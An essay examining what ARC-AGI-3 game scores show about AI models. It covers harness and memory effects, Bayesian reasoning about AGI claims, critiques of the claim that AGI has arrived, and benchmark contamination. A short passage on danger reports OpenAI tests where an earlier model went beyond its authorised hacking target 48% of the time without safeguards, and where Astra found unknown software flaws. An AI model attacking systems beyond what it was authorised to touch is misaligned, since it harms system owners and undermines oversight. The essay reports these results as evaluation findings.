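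The software also contained very little that would help solve a game. Its prompt listed the available actions without explaining them or mentioning that the game had an objective. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which an outside controller restarts levels and chooses prompts, while the coding agent has to figure out the game on its own.

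In one game, m0r0, the model supplied a strategy itself. The player controls two markers that move in mirrored directions, and the direction key that brings them together changes between some levels. In all three Opus 5 runs, the model reused the direction from level four in level five, where it was wrong. In two of the runs, it then rewrote its program so that the model had to supply the direction each time. When the direction changed again in level six, the model found the right one within a few moves in those two runs. In the third, it had saved the level-five direction as a fixed value and got level six wrong as well.

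That doesn't make the software unimportant. Fox and colleagues, whose PRO-LONG harness supplied the loop for the Strands runs, removed parts of it to see what mattered. They used GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% officially on the hidden games, and tested it on the public ones:

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Full coding tools, no automatic log | 24.0% |
| Log, with file reading only | 23.1% |
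| Log, with text search added | 27.2% |
| Log, with Python added as well | 38.3% |
| Log, with full coding tools | 41.2% |

A complete log was not much use until the model could analyse it with code. Once it could, it hardly needed its own notes. When all the files it had written were deleted after every call, its score fell only to 40.7%. The log helped most in games where the current grid shows little about how the game works. In m0r0, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

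Besides memory, these harnesses let a model run programs on the log without using any moves. It can test a theory against everything that has already happened, or search for a route of more than 50 moves before making the first one. The high scores for these systems therefore come partly from having a computer, which the human testers lacked.

Fox and colleagues also report that luck can raise scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in a single run, but taking the best of five attempts at each game raised its score to 60.1%. ARC Prize's verified scores come from single runs, so they aren't comparable with best-of-several scores.

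### The Duke experiment

ARC Prize's main evidence against custom harnesses is an experiment it ran before the launch. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while they had access to only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On bp35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without that harness.

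*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses on games their builders have seen does not carry over to new ones. The Decoder accordingly described the 97.1% as a result on a known environment and the 0% as a result on an unfamiliar one. But neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games that the paper says the researchers had. By the paper's account, then, both games were new, and the harness helped greatly with one and not at all with the other. This is evidence that harnesses transfer to some new games but not others.

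The model may have been the bottleneck on bp35, which most human testers also failed to finish. Opus 5 completed that game inside AVO. With PRO-LONG, a later harness from Duke, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% over all the public games, although PRO-LONG's builders could study those games first.

### Is memory outside help?

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure an AI system's general intelligence, not the intelligence of the people who prepared it for the test. If an engineer looks at the games, notices that the model confuses two objects, and writes a program to label them, the engineer has done part of the task. This is a strong argument against harnesses that contain strategies for the games.

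The argument is weaker against memory. Human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, and nobody considered this help. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and AI systems with the same procedure as far as possible. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness. Harnesses with code are further from the human test.

ARC Prize can reply that the Standard harness doesn't take memory away. It provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. A person with severe amnesia can get a lot done with a notebook, and an intelligent enough one would quickly work out what to put in it. Astra seems to have learned some of this skill, since it scored eight times as high as Sol under the same conditions.

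A low score could then mean that the model didn't understand the game, or that it understood but didn't leave itself adequate notes. Astra completed the same games with its memory intact, so it very likely lost points under the Standard harness because it failed to keep track of what it had learned, not because it couldn't learn it. We can't tell which explanation is right for a model tested only under the Standard harness.

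Treating every provider identically doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. ARC Prize said its standardised approach keeps comparisons fair. But if one company's models do most of their useful reasoning in visible replies and another's do it in private, deleting the private reasoning will lower the second company's scores more. This could explain some of the official gap between Opus 5 and Sol.

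### Chollet's rule

After OpenAI published its study, François Chollet proposed excluding harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder. He would allow general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of the provider's interface could turn on. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

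The rule works well in the clearest cases. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, which shouldn't count. Retained reasoning and compaction should count, because OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

Other cases are harder to judge. NVIDIA built AVO for other work, but connected it to ARC-AGI-3 through an interface designed for the games, borrowing ideas from VISTA. Strands offers its toolkit to everyone, but the loop it used came from researchers who had developed and tested it partly on ARC-AGI-3. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt. An earlier version played Pokémon without any tools made for the game, and a later one addresses the demands of ARC-AGI-3. When the model writes its own strategies during the game,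 the objection that its score reflects the harness builders' abilities is much weaker.

The rule also depends on where a feature is. A better memory that outside researchers add to a model for this test counts as a custom harness, but it becomes a permitted setting if the provider later offers it to all its customers. *ARC-AGI-3* expects this to happen with the best ideas, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The paper also admits that a model may be using tools behind its provider's interface that ARC Prize can't see. A company could put something made for the benchmark there, so enforcing the rule would depend on the company's honesty.

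Even an ordinary memory feature can make a score misleading if it carries information from one attempt to another. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 when it started with notes from GPT-5.6. The memory feature may be completely general, but with those notes Gemini was no longer new to the games. A benchmark with a rule about where the software came from also needs a rule about what is in its memory when the test begins.

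It would be better to judge the software by whether it helps, unchanged, with tasks its builders have not seen than by its origin. There is some evidence of this for PRO-LONG. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it raised GPT-5.6's progress over five attempts from 13.5% to 24.5% on the game's scoring scale. For ARC-AGI-3 itself, the evidence for the Provider Adapter is stronger, because ARC Prize tested it on hidden games.

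### A model or an assembled system

The distinction between a model and the system around it is partly a matter of degree, but the scores fall into recognisable groups.

| What played | Games | Who measured it | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 62.7% | A model relying on its own notes |
| Astra, Provider Adapter | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 99.9% | A model with its provider's memory features |
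| GPT-5.6 Sol, two settings | Public | OpenAI | 38.3% | A model with its provider's memory features |
| Opus 5 in AVO | Public | NVIDIA | 100.00% | An assembled system |
| Opus 5 in Strands | Public | Strands Agents | 99.95% | An assembled system |
| Opus 4.6, Duke harness | Two public games | ARC Prize | 97.1% and 0% | An assembled system, on single games |

Astra's 99.9% supports a claim about Astra as people can actually use it. The Provider Adapter gave Astra neither code to run nor advice about the games. It let the model use its own past thinking, which is a normal part of how OpenAI's products work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in putting the score in the last group, arguing that it came from "an assembled system, and the thing on sale is a model". The same article notes that any developer can use the features in question.

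It does not support the stronger claim that Astra can solve the games through any reasonable interface. The relevant score for that claim is 62.7%. The results from NVIDIA and Strands support a different claim, that Opus 5 was capable enough to complete the public games once engineers gave it a suitable memory and, in the Strands case, code to analyse that memory. NVIDIA points out that its result does not cover the hidden sets.

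## Does a perfect score imply general intelligence?

Passing a test is necessary for AGI if any AGI would pass, and sufficient if only an AGI would pass. For example, being able to read a number plate across the road is necessary for being a good driver, but not sufficient. Similarly, ARC Prize holds that an AGI would solve ARC-AGI-3, but that solving it doesn't prove a system is AGI.

### What ARC Prize has claimed

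The foundation held this view long before Astra. In December 2024, it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, but wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" and that he didn't think o3 was AGI.

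Chollet's evidence was that o3 still failed at things people find easy. Even with the larger budget, it failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles. He also expected it to score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would score over 95% without training.

Astra completed every level of ARC-AGI-3, so it made no such mistakes there. The foundation's reasons for caution in September therefore concern the games rather than the model. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as tightly bounded in scope and format, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals.

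Each of these properties makes the games easier than ordinary life. The format is bounded, so everything that matters is on one small grid and the player has only a few kinds of move, whereas someone starting a new job has to work out which of the many things around them matter. The rules are deterministic, so a player who has seen a key rotate a bucket can expect it to do so again in the same situation. A doctor whose patient recovers after taking a drug can't be sure the drug was responsible. The goals are closed, so the player finds out when they have won, but a researcher gets no comparable signal that a question was worth asking.

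Chollet said in April that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. This is consistent with the view that a perfect score wouldn't prove a model is AGI, because evidence can make a claim more probable without proving it.

### How much a pass should change the probability of AGI

Bayes' rule shows how to update the probability of a claim after an observation. It combines the probability before the observation with how likely the observation would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

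P(AGI | pass) = P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) / [P(pass | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(pass | not AGI) × P(not AGI)]

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that, before testing, a new model has a 10% chance of being AGI, and that an AGI has a 95% chance of passing. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be AGI, and 95 of those would pass.

The chance that a passing model is AGI depends on how many of the 900 models that are not AGI would also pass. If 5% of them would, 45 pass along with the 95 that are AGI, so about 68% of the 140 passing models are AGI. If 60% would, 540 pass, and only about 15% of the 635 passing models are AGI.

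A failure is more informative than a pass. In the first case, 5 of the 860 models that fail are AGI, and in the second, 5 of the 365 that fail are. Both are about 1%. So people can agree that a failure would nearly rule out AGI and still disagree a lot about what a pass shows.

The starting probability matters too:

| Probability of AGI before the test | After a pass, if 5% of non-AGI systems would pass | After a pass, if 60% would |
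|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 68% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 61% |

If someone gives a model a 10% chance of being AGI before the test, a pass should raise that above 50% only if fewer than about one in nine comparable non-AGI systems would pass. Comparable systems are models about as advanced as Astra and trained in similar ways. Including calculators and chess programs, which would all fail, would make the test look more selective than it is.

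The 95% in the example also depends on the definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compares the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property, generality. On this view, GPT-4 was an AGI even though it scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1, so failing an ARC test is little evidence that a model isn't AGI. ARC Prize's claim that an AGI would pass makes sense only if AGI has to be good at learning unfamiliar things.

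Among people who accept that condition, the main question is how often systems that aren't general would pass.

### How often would a system that isn't general pass?

The older ARC tests provide some evidence. If every AGI would solve ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize believes, then a model that fails it is not AGI, whatever it scored before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to OpenAI, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small show the same pattern. By ARC Prize's own reasoning, then, several models that aren't AGI have done very well on ARC-AGI-1, and a false-pass rate of 60% would not be an outlandish guess for that test. (The Standard harness may have held some of these models back on the games, which would weaken the argument.)

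ARC-AGI-3 may be more selective, since it was hard for models that had mastered the grids. But it seems to have quickly become less selective. By mid-November, at least five more models from three companies had scored above 96%. Someone who was fairly sure in September that only an AGI could pass should probably be less sure after these results, unless they also think three companies reached AGI within ten weeks.

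Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, explain how a system could solve the grid puzzles without being very general. They define intelligence much as Chollet does, but with more emphasis on variety. By their definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds and the less knowledge it needs.

Pfister and Jud argue that all the grid puzzles have the same underlying structure. The solver has to find a rule that turns one grid into another, and can build every such rule from a small set of operations, such as mirroring a shape or changing its colour. It can test a candidate rule on the example pairs before answering. A program can therefore try huge numbers of combinations until one fits. They think o3 did something like this, at great cost.

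Pfister and Jud think most real problems don't allow this. A traveller planning a journey has to decide what kind of problem it is, for instance one of minimising cost and time, before comparing routes. They call the first step exploration and the second exploitation, and they argue that the grid puzzles need only exploitation because the format already defines the problem. People also usually can't test a solution as often as they like before committing to it.

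Their paper predates ARC-AGI-3, which partly answers these objections. The player has to work out what counts as winning, so the format no longer defines the whole problem, and blind trial and error lowers the score because every move counts. But some of the shortcut remains. Because the games are deterministic, a player that has worked out the rules can still search for a solution without making a move.

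Pfister and Jud also use the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no method beats any other averaged over all possible optimisation problems, so a method that does better on one group of problems must do worse on the rest. General intelligence is still possible because the real world has regularities that a learner can exploit. But the theorems imply that every successful learner relies on assumptions about the world, and that stronger assumptions make it more efficient in fewer situations. A model that assumes the same move always has the same effect will learn ARC-AGI-3 games quickly. That assumption would mislead it in a negotiation, and its score on the games can't show whether it would notice that the assumption was wrong.

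Preparation for the test could also let a narrower system pass, if developers train a model on large numbers of similar games.

### Why puzzle scores mean more for people

The same score can be good evidence of general ability in a person and weak evidence in a machine. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it does. A construct, such as anxiety or intelligence, cannot be observed directly, so testers have to support their claim indirectly. For example, they can show that the tasks are a fair sample of the ability, or that scores agree with other measures of it and predict what people do outside the test.

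For human intelligence tests, much of this support comes from the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and psychologists have confirmed it many times since. This is why a set of abstract puzzles can help predict someone's vocabulary, even though the puzzles contain no words.

Abilities that go together in people don't have to go together in machines. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no vocabulary. Researchers would have to show that puzzle-solving goes together with other abilities in a given kind of AI system before using a puzzle score to predict those abilities.

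In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found common weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined an ability, chose tasks for it and scored the results. Only 16% of the benchmark studies used statistical tests to compare models.

ARC-AGI-3 is better than many benchmarks in this respect because ARC Prize defines what it wants to measure and explains how the games require it. Its human testing is also unusually extensive, but it established that people can finish the games and how many moves they take. It didn't establish whether people who are good at the games are good at anything else, let alone whether this is true of language models.

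Other tests do show some correlation between models' abilities. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, much as people do. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than a single factor.

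These correlations may have a different cause from the human ones. Language models differ greatly in size and amount of training text, and a model with more of both will usually be better at everything. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the common factor resembled intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model had already learned.

A correlation across hundreds of models may also be much weaker among the few best ones. Height helps a lot in basketball, but it's a poor guide to which professional player will score the most. Since a claim of AGI is about one of the best models, the useful evidence is how ARC-AGI-3 scores relate to other results among those models.

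### How Astra did on other tests

OpenAI published Astra's scores on dozens of tests at launch. This table shows some of them, alongside the scores of the previous model and the best competitor in OpenAI's comparison.

| Test | Subject | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best competitor listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work on a computer | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
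| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating computer programs | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 74.1% | 72.7% | 73.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 91.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% (Claude Opus 5) |
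| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% | not listed | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Some of these figures changed after publication. OpenAI lowered Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%, according to The Next Web.

Astra improved a lot in mathematics, scientific computing and professional work, but barely at all in online research. In software engineering, it beat Sol by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE but by 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9% to 37.3%). It scored nearly eight points below Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. These results are impressive but uneven, and they don't suggest that all of Astra's abilities improved along with its ARC-AGI-3 score.

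Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found even less change overall. On its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra. On its coding agent index, Astra scored 67, the same as two older Anthropic models, while Fable 5.1 scored 70.

The Next Web reports clear gains within these averages. On a test of knowledge, Astra's rate of made-up answers was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. Astra also scored about 80 points higher than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks, using the Elo scale, which rates competitors by how often they beat each other. But it scored about 80 points lower on a test weighted by the economic value of the tasks, and it did worse on banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. The lower score on economically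 valuable tasks counts against a claim that Astra is AGI in the sense of OpenAI's charter, which is about that kind of work.

We can compare the index with ARC-AGI-3 directly for three models, using the Standard harness so that the ARC scores are comparable:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 63.1 |
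| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 61.2 |

Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the gap between Astra and Sol on ARC-AGI-3 would have been a very poor guide to their gap on the index. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but only 0.3 points higher on the index.

A defender of ARC-AGI-3 can reply that this is what we should expect. The index mostly measures skills that models already have, while the games measure how well they acquire new ones, and a better learner doesn't necessarily know more. A new employee who learns fast may be no better at the job on the first day than a slower colleague. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the score less useful as evidence of AGI. If a better learner may do no better on most existing tests, we need other evidence that its learning extends beyond games.

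The flat result may also be partly due to that version of the index. Artificial Analysis replaced it the next day with one that has harder tasks and more private test sets.

### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think this way of testing sets the bar too high. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, argued that existing language models already had general intelligence.

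They think we should judge machines the way we judge each other. We infer that other people understand something from what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. As they write in the comment, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

They also reject several requirements that critics impose only on machines. According to Johnson, writing for their university, they argue that a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since people have false memories and biases, or master every field, since no person does. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass people. It does need breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence in each.

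Chen and his co-authors then sort the evidence into levels. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Very few people reach the highest level, revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors say that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

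Astra strengthens this argument. When the comment appeared, a critic could have objected that the models it described couldn't learn an unfamiliar game that many ordinary people can finish. ARC-AGI-3 measured this ability a month later, and every model scored below 1%. By September, the objection no longer held. If we knew a person only through text, and they could do research-level mathematics, write working software and figure out 55 unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical successful player, nobody would doubt that they were generally intelligent.

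The comment conflicts with ARC Prize's definition on one point, which is whether intelligence depends on how efficiently a skill is learned. Models need far more data than children do to learn a concept, and the comment responds that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. By Chollet's definition, the two masters would differ in intelligence despite having the same skill.

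Even if Chen and his co-authors' argument is correct, it doesn't show that a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is sufficient for AGI. They rely on many kinds of evidence together and say that no single test is decisive.

### Replies to the *Nature* comment

Critics first questioned the authors' terms. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", even though many definitions of AGI demand more than we would demand of one person. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed a similar shift. The authors require a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the authors call the objection human-centred. Story found this puzzling because the authors' definition was already human-centred.

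Others reject the inference from behaviour. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces it to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection at Daily Nous doesn't require rejecting functionalism outright. He argued that when we judge a person by their answers, our knowledge that a human brain produced them is also evidence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to look more closely after learning that many people had been trying to make convincing imitations.

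In terms of Bayes' rule, Maudlin's point is about false passes, where something passes a test without being intelligent. Short of cheating, a person has very few ways to do research-level mathematics without being intelligent, but a machine trained on a large share of everything people have written may have many. The same behaviour can therefore justify a more confident conclusion about a person than about a machine, without prejudice against machines.

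Maudlin used the example of an enormous look-up table, as Chollet had. The example works as an objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but it has less force against ARC-AGI-3, because a table can't contain the right moves for a game that the table's makers have never seen. If Astra had a shortcut, it was more flexible than stored answers.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues that general intelligence would presumably lead to high benchmark scores, but high scores don't establish general intelligence. It adds that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from photographs that didn't, and then sorted new photographs correctly. They had passed a test with hidden items, but few would conclude that they could reason flexibly about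 people.

Their more recent example is about judging whether news sources are reliable. Language models often reached the same verdicts as human evaluators but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the material was explicit about the uncertainty.

How a system reaches its answers should matter even to someone who only cares about behaviour, because two systems that agree on every test item but work differently may behave differently in situations the test didn't cover. For example, the games never require a player to admit that the evidence is insufficient, since the player can always get more evidence by making a move.

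Other parts of the reply are more dated, such as the claims that current systems struggle with long reasoning and can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. The studies behind the claim about jobs are from 2023, so they are weak evidence about Astra.

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply and has long criticized claims about language models, responded to Astra on the day of its launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for years. But he didn't accept the result as proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". He thought the key question was how robust the ability is. He suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and would do best where answers can be checked automatically.

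Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reports. This is a weaker claim than Marcus's prediction of what the evidence will show, so later tests could prove Marcus wrong without contradicting Knoop.

Three days after the launch, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that the post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but criticises Marcus for using ten requirements from a bet instead of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which he had helped develop. Forrester thinks several of the ten look more like requirements for superintelligence. The criticism is fair if Marcus meant them as a definition of AGI.

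### Whether a model is AGI and whether it is dangerous

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI assesses those under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity based on other tests. That rating doesn't depend on whether Astra is AGI.

One of these, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that these older flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra without its safeguards broke into hardened web browsers, also through previously unknown flaws. The public version refuses to create such attacks.

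A model's abilities also don't determine how it will behave. In another test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether they would attack something they weren't supposed to. Sol, which was much worse at the games, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

A system that isn't AGI can still be unsafe. A system that could learn any human skill as efficiently as people do could learn to attack computers unless its makers prevented it, but a system can also be very good at attacking computers without being able to learn everything else. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Live Science. At the time, people were still arguing about whether Astra itself was AGI.

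## Can a model pass by preparing for the test?

A model can score well on a test of general intelligence without much general ability if it has memorised the answers, if it can try enough combinations of ready-made operations, or if its developers have trained it on so many similar tasks that the hidden ones are mostly familiar. ARC-AGI-3 prevents models from passing by memorisation or blind trial fairly well, but it is much less clear whether it prevents them from passing by training on similar games.

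### Memorising the tasks

Results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games show how much it helps to have seen a task before. An agent that Agno built on GPT-5.6 scored 100% on them, but only in what the company calls warm runs, where the agent used what it had learned from earlier runs. A model that saw the tasks in training has the same kind of advantage, but what it learned can't be deleted as easily as an agent's notes.

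The public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have been on GitHub for years, along with their solutions and programs that solve them. Many leading language models trained on GitHub's contents, as ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* acknowledges. One way to look for memorising is to compare a system's scores on public and hidden puzzles:

| System | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
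| 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% |
| Ryan Greenblatt's method, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |
| o3 preview | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 172 times the computing | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The 2020 winner has the largest gap, at 22 points. With 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones, luck would typically produce a gap of about 4 or 5 points. The program's author wrote its operations by hand and probably chose ones that suited the public puzzles. The program was not a language model and had not been trained on data from GitHub.

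ARC Prize warned that the public puzzles might be easier. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Greenblatt's method, which has GPT-4o write many programs and picks the most promising, did equally well on both sets.

Hidden tasks can leak too. Pfister and Jud point out that competitors could run their programs on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles several hundred times. They never saw the puzzles, but they could use their scores to learn which changes helped. Lukas Donkers, who worked on the ARC-AGI-3 games, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the games used for the competition run only on ARC Prize's servers, because AI labs could train their models on leaked copies.

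Astra's 99.9% comes from the semi-private games, which three earlier OpenAI models had already played through the company's interface. There is no sign that OpenAI kept records of those games or trained on them. Any records would also have been of limited use, because the earlier models probably saw few of the later levels, which carry most of the points. Two of them scored below 1%, and the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%.

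### The two versions of o3

The o3 preview that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 had trained on ARC puzzles. Chollet said it had trained on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 puzzles. (In a later analysis, ARC Prize gave the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be far more.) Using the public training set was within the rules, since it exists for that purpose, and OpenAI said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the model's training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped.

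The preview's scores on public and semi-private puzzles differed by 7.1 and 4.0 points, gaps small enough to be due to chance. The model doesn't seem to have relied much on remembering particular puzzles.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and that version scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Comparing this with the earlier 87.5% gives poor evidence about the effect of preparation, because the model and the test had both changed, and any of the changes could have caused the drop. According to ARC Prize, the released o3 had less computing power for each answer, could process images, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, although some indirect exposure was likely. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about ten times as long as those in the earlier test.

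### Searching through combinations

A program can solve grid puzzles by trying combinations of ready-made operations until one fits all the examples. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step combinations and 100 million four-step ones, and a computer can check them without understanding any of them.

The 2020 winner worked like this and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. In 2024, ARC Prize said that such a search could solve ARC-AGI-1 if there were no limit on computing power, and that it wouldn't be very expensive for someone with a data centre. The competition limits computing power partly for this reason.

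Pfister and Jud's argument that o3 succeeded in much the same way relies heavily on how much o3 cost to run. The cheaper run on the 100 semi-private puzzles cost $2,012, or about $20 per puzzle. Pfister and Jud put the more expensive run at $346,000, or $3,460 per puzzle, and it solved about 12 more puzzles. They argue that a solver that understood the puzzles should find the rule within its first few attempts.

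The cost is good evidence that o3 tried a great many possibilities, but weaker evidence that these were combinations of ready-made operations. For the second claim, Pfister and Jud rely on a remark by Chollet, who did not work at OpenAI, that o3 had to explore an enormous number of paths through "program space". Unlike the 2020 winner, o3 had no hand-written library of operations. If it thought of suitable operations itself, it was doing part of what the test is supposed to measure, unless it had learned them from ARC puzzles in training.

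We can test the argument on ARC-AGI-3, because a 2025 preview competition used some of its games but scored them differently, ranking entries by the number of levels completed and counting moves only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an entry that involved no training. The program divides the screen into single-coloured regions and guesses which ones are worth clicking. It keeps a map of every position it has reached and every move it has tried there, then heads for the nearest untried move.

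This program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games when allowed up to 96,000 moves per game. It completed 19 when Rudakov and colleagues limited it to 4,000. An entry based on GPT-4.1 completed five levels of the three hidden games, one fewer than a program that moved at random. So under a rule that hardly penalises moves, trying them systematically was enough to complete more than half of the levels and beat a language model.

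The current rule removes nearly all of this advantage. If people take 50 moves to finish a level, ARC Prize would stop the search after 250. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, so trying moves blindly in the games can't explain its score. At most, it could have searched in its private reasoning once it had worked out the rules.

### Training on lookalikes

Keeping a benchmark's puzzles hidden offers little protection if a developer can produce more of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles, automatically discards the wrong solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to the right ones. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. After millions of puzzles, most of the hidden ones will resemble something the model has practised.

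Producing the puzzles is not hard. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that combines a layout, a rule for selecting objects, and an action. For example, the layout might contain a hollow yellow rectangle and some red cells. Turning the cells inside the rectangle green makes one puzzle, and turning the cells above it green makes another. Thirty layouts, 30 selection rules and 30 actions would give 27,000 combinations, although not all would make sense. When the researchers checked 1,600 generated puzzles by hand, they had to correct only 6.2%.

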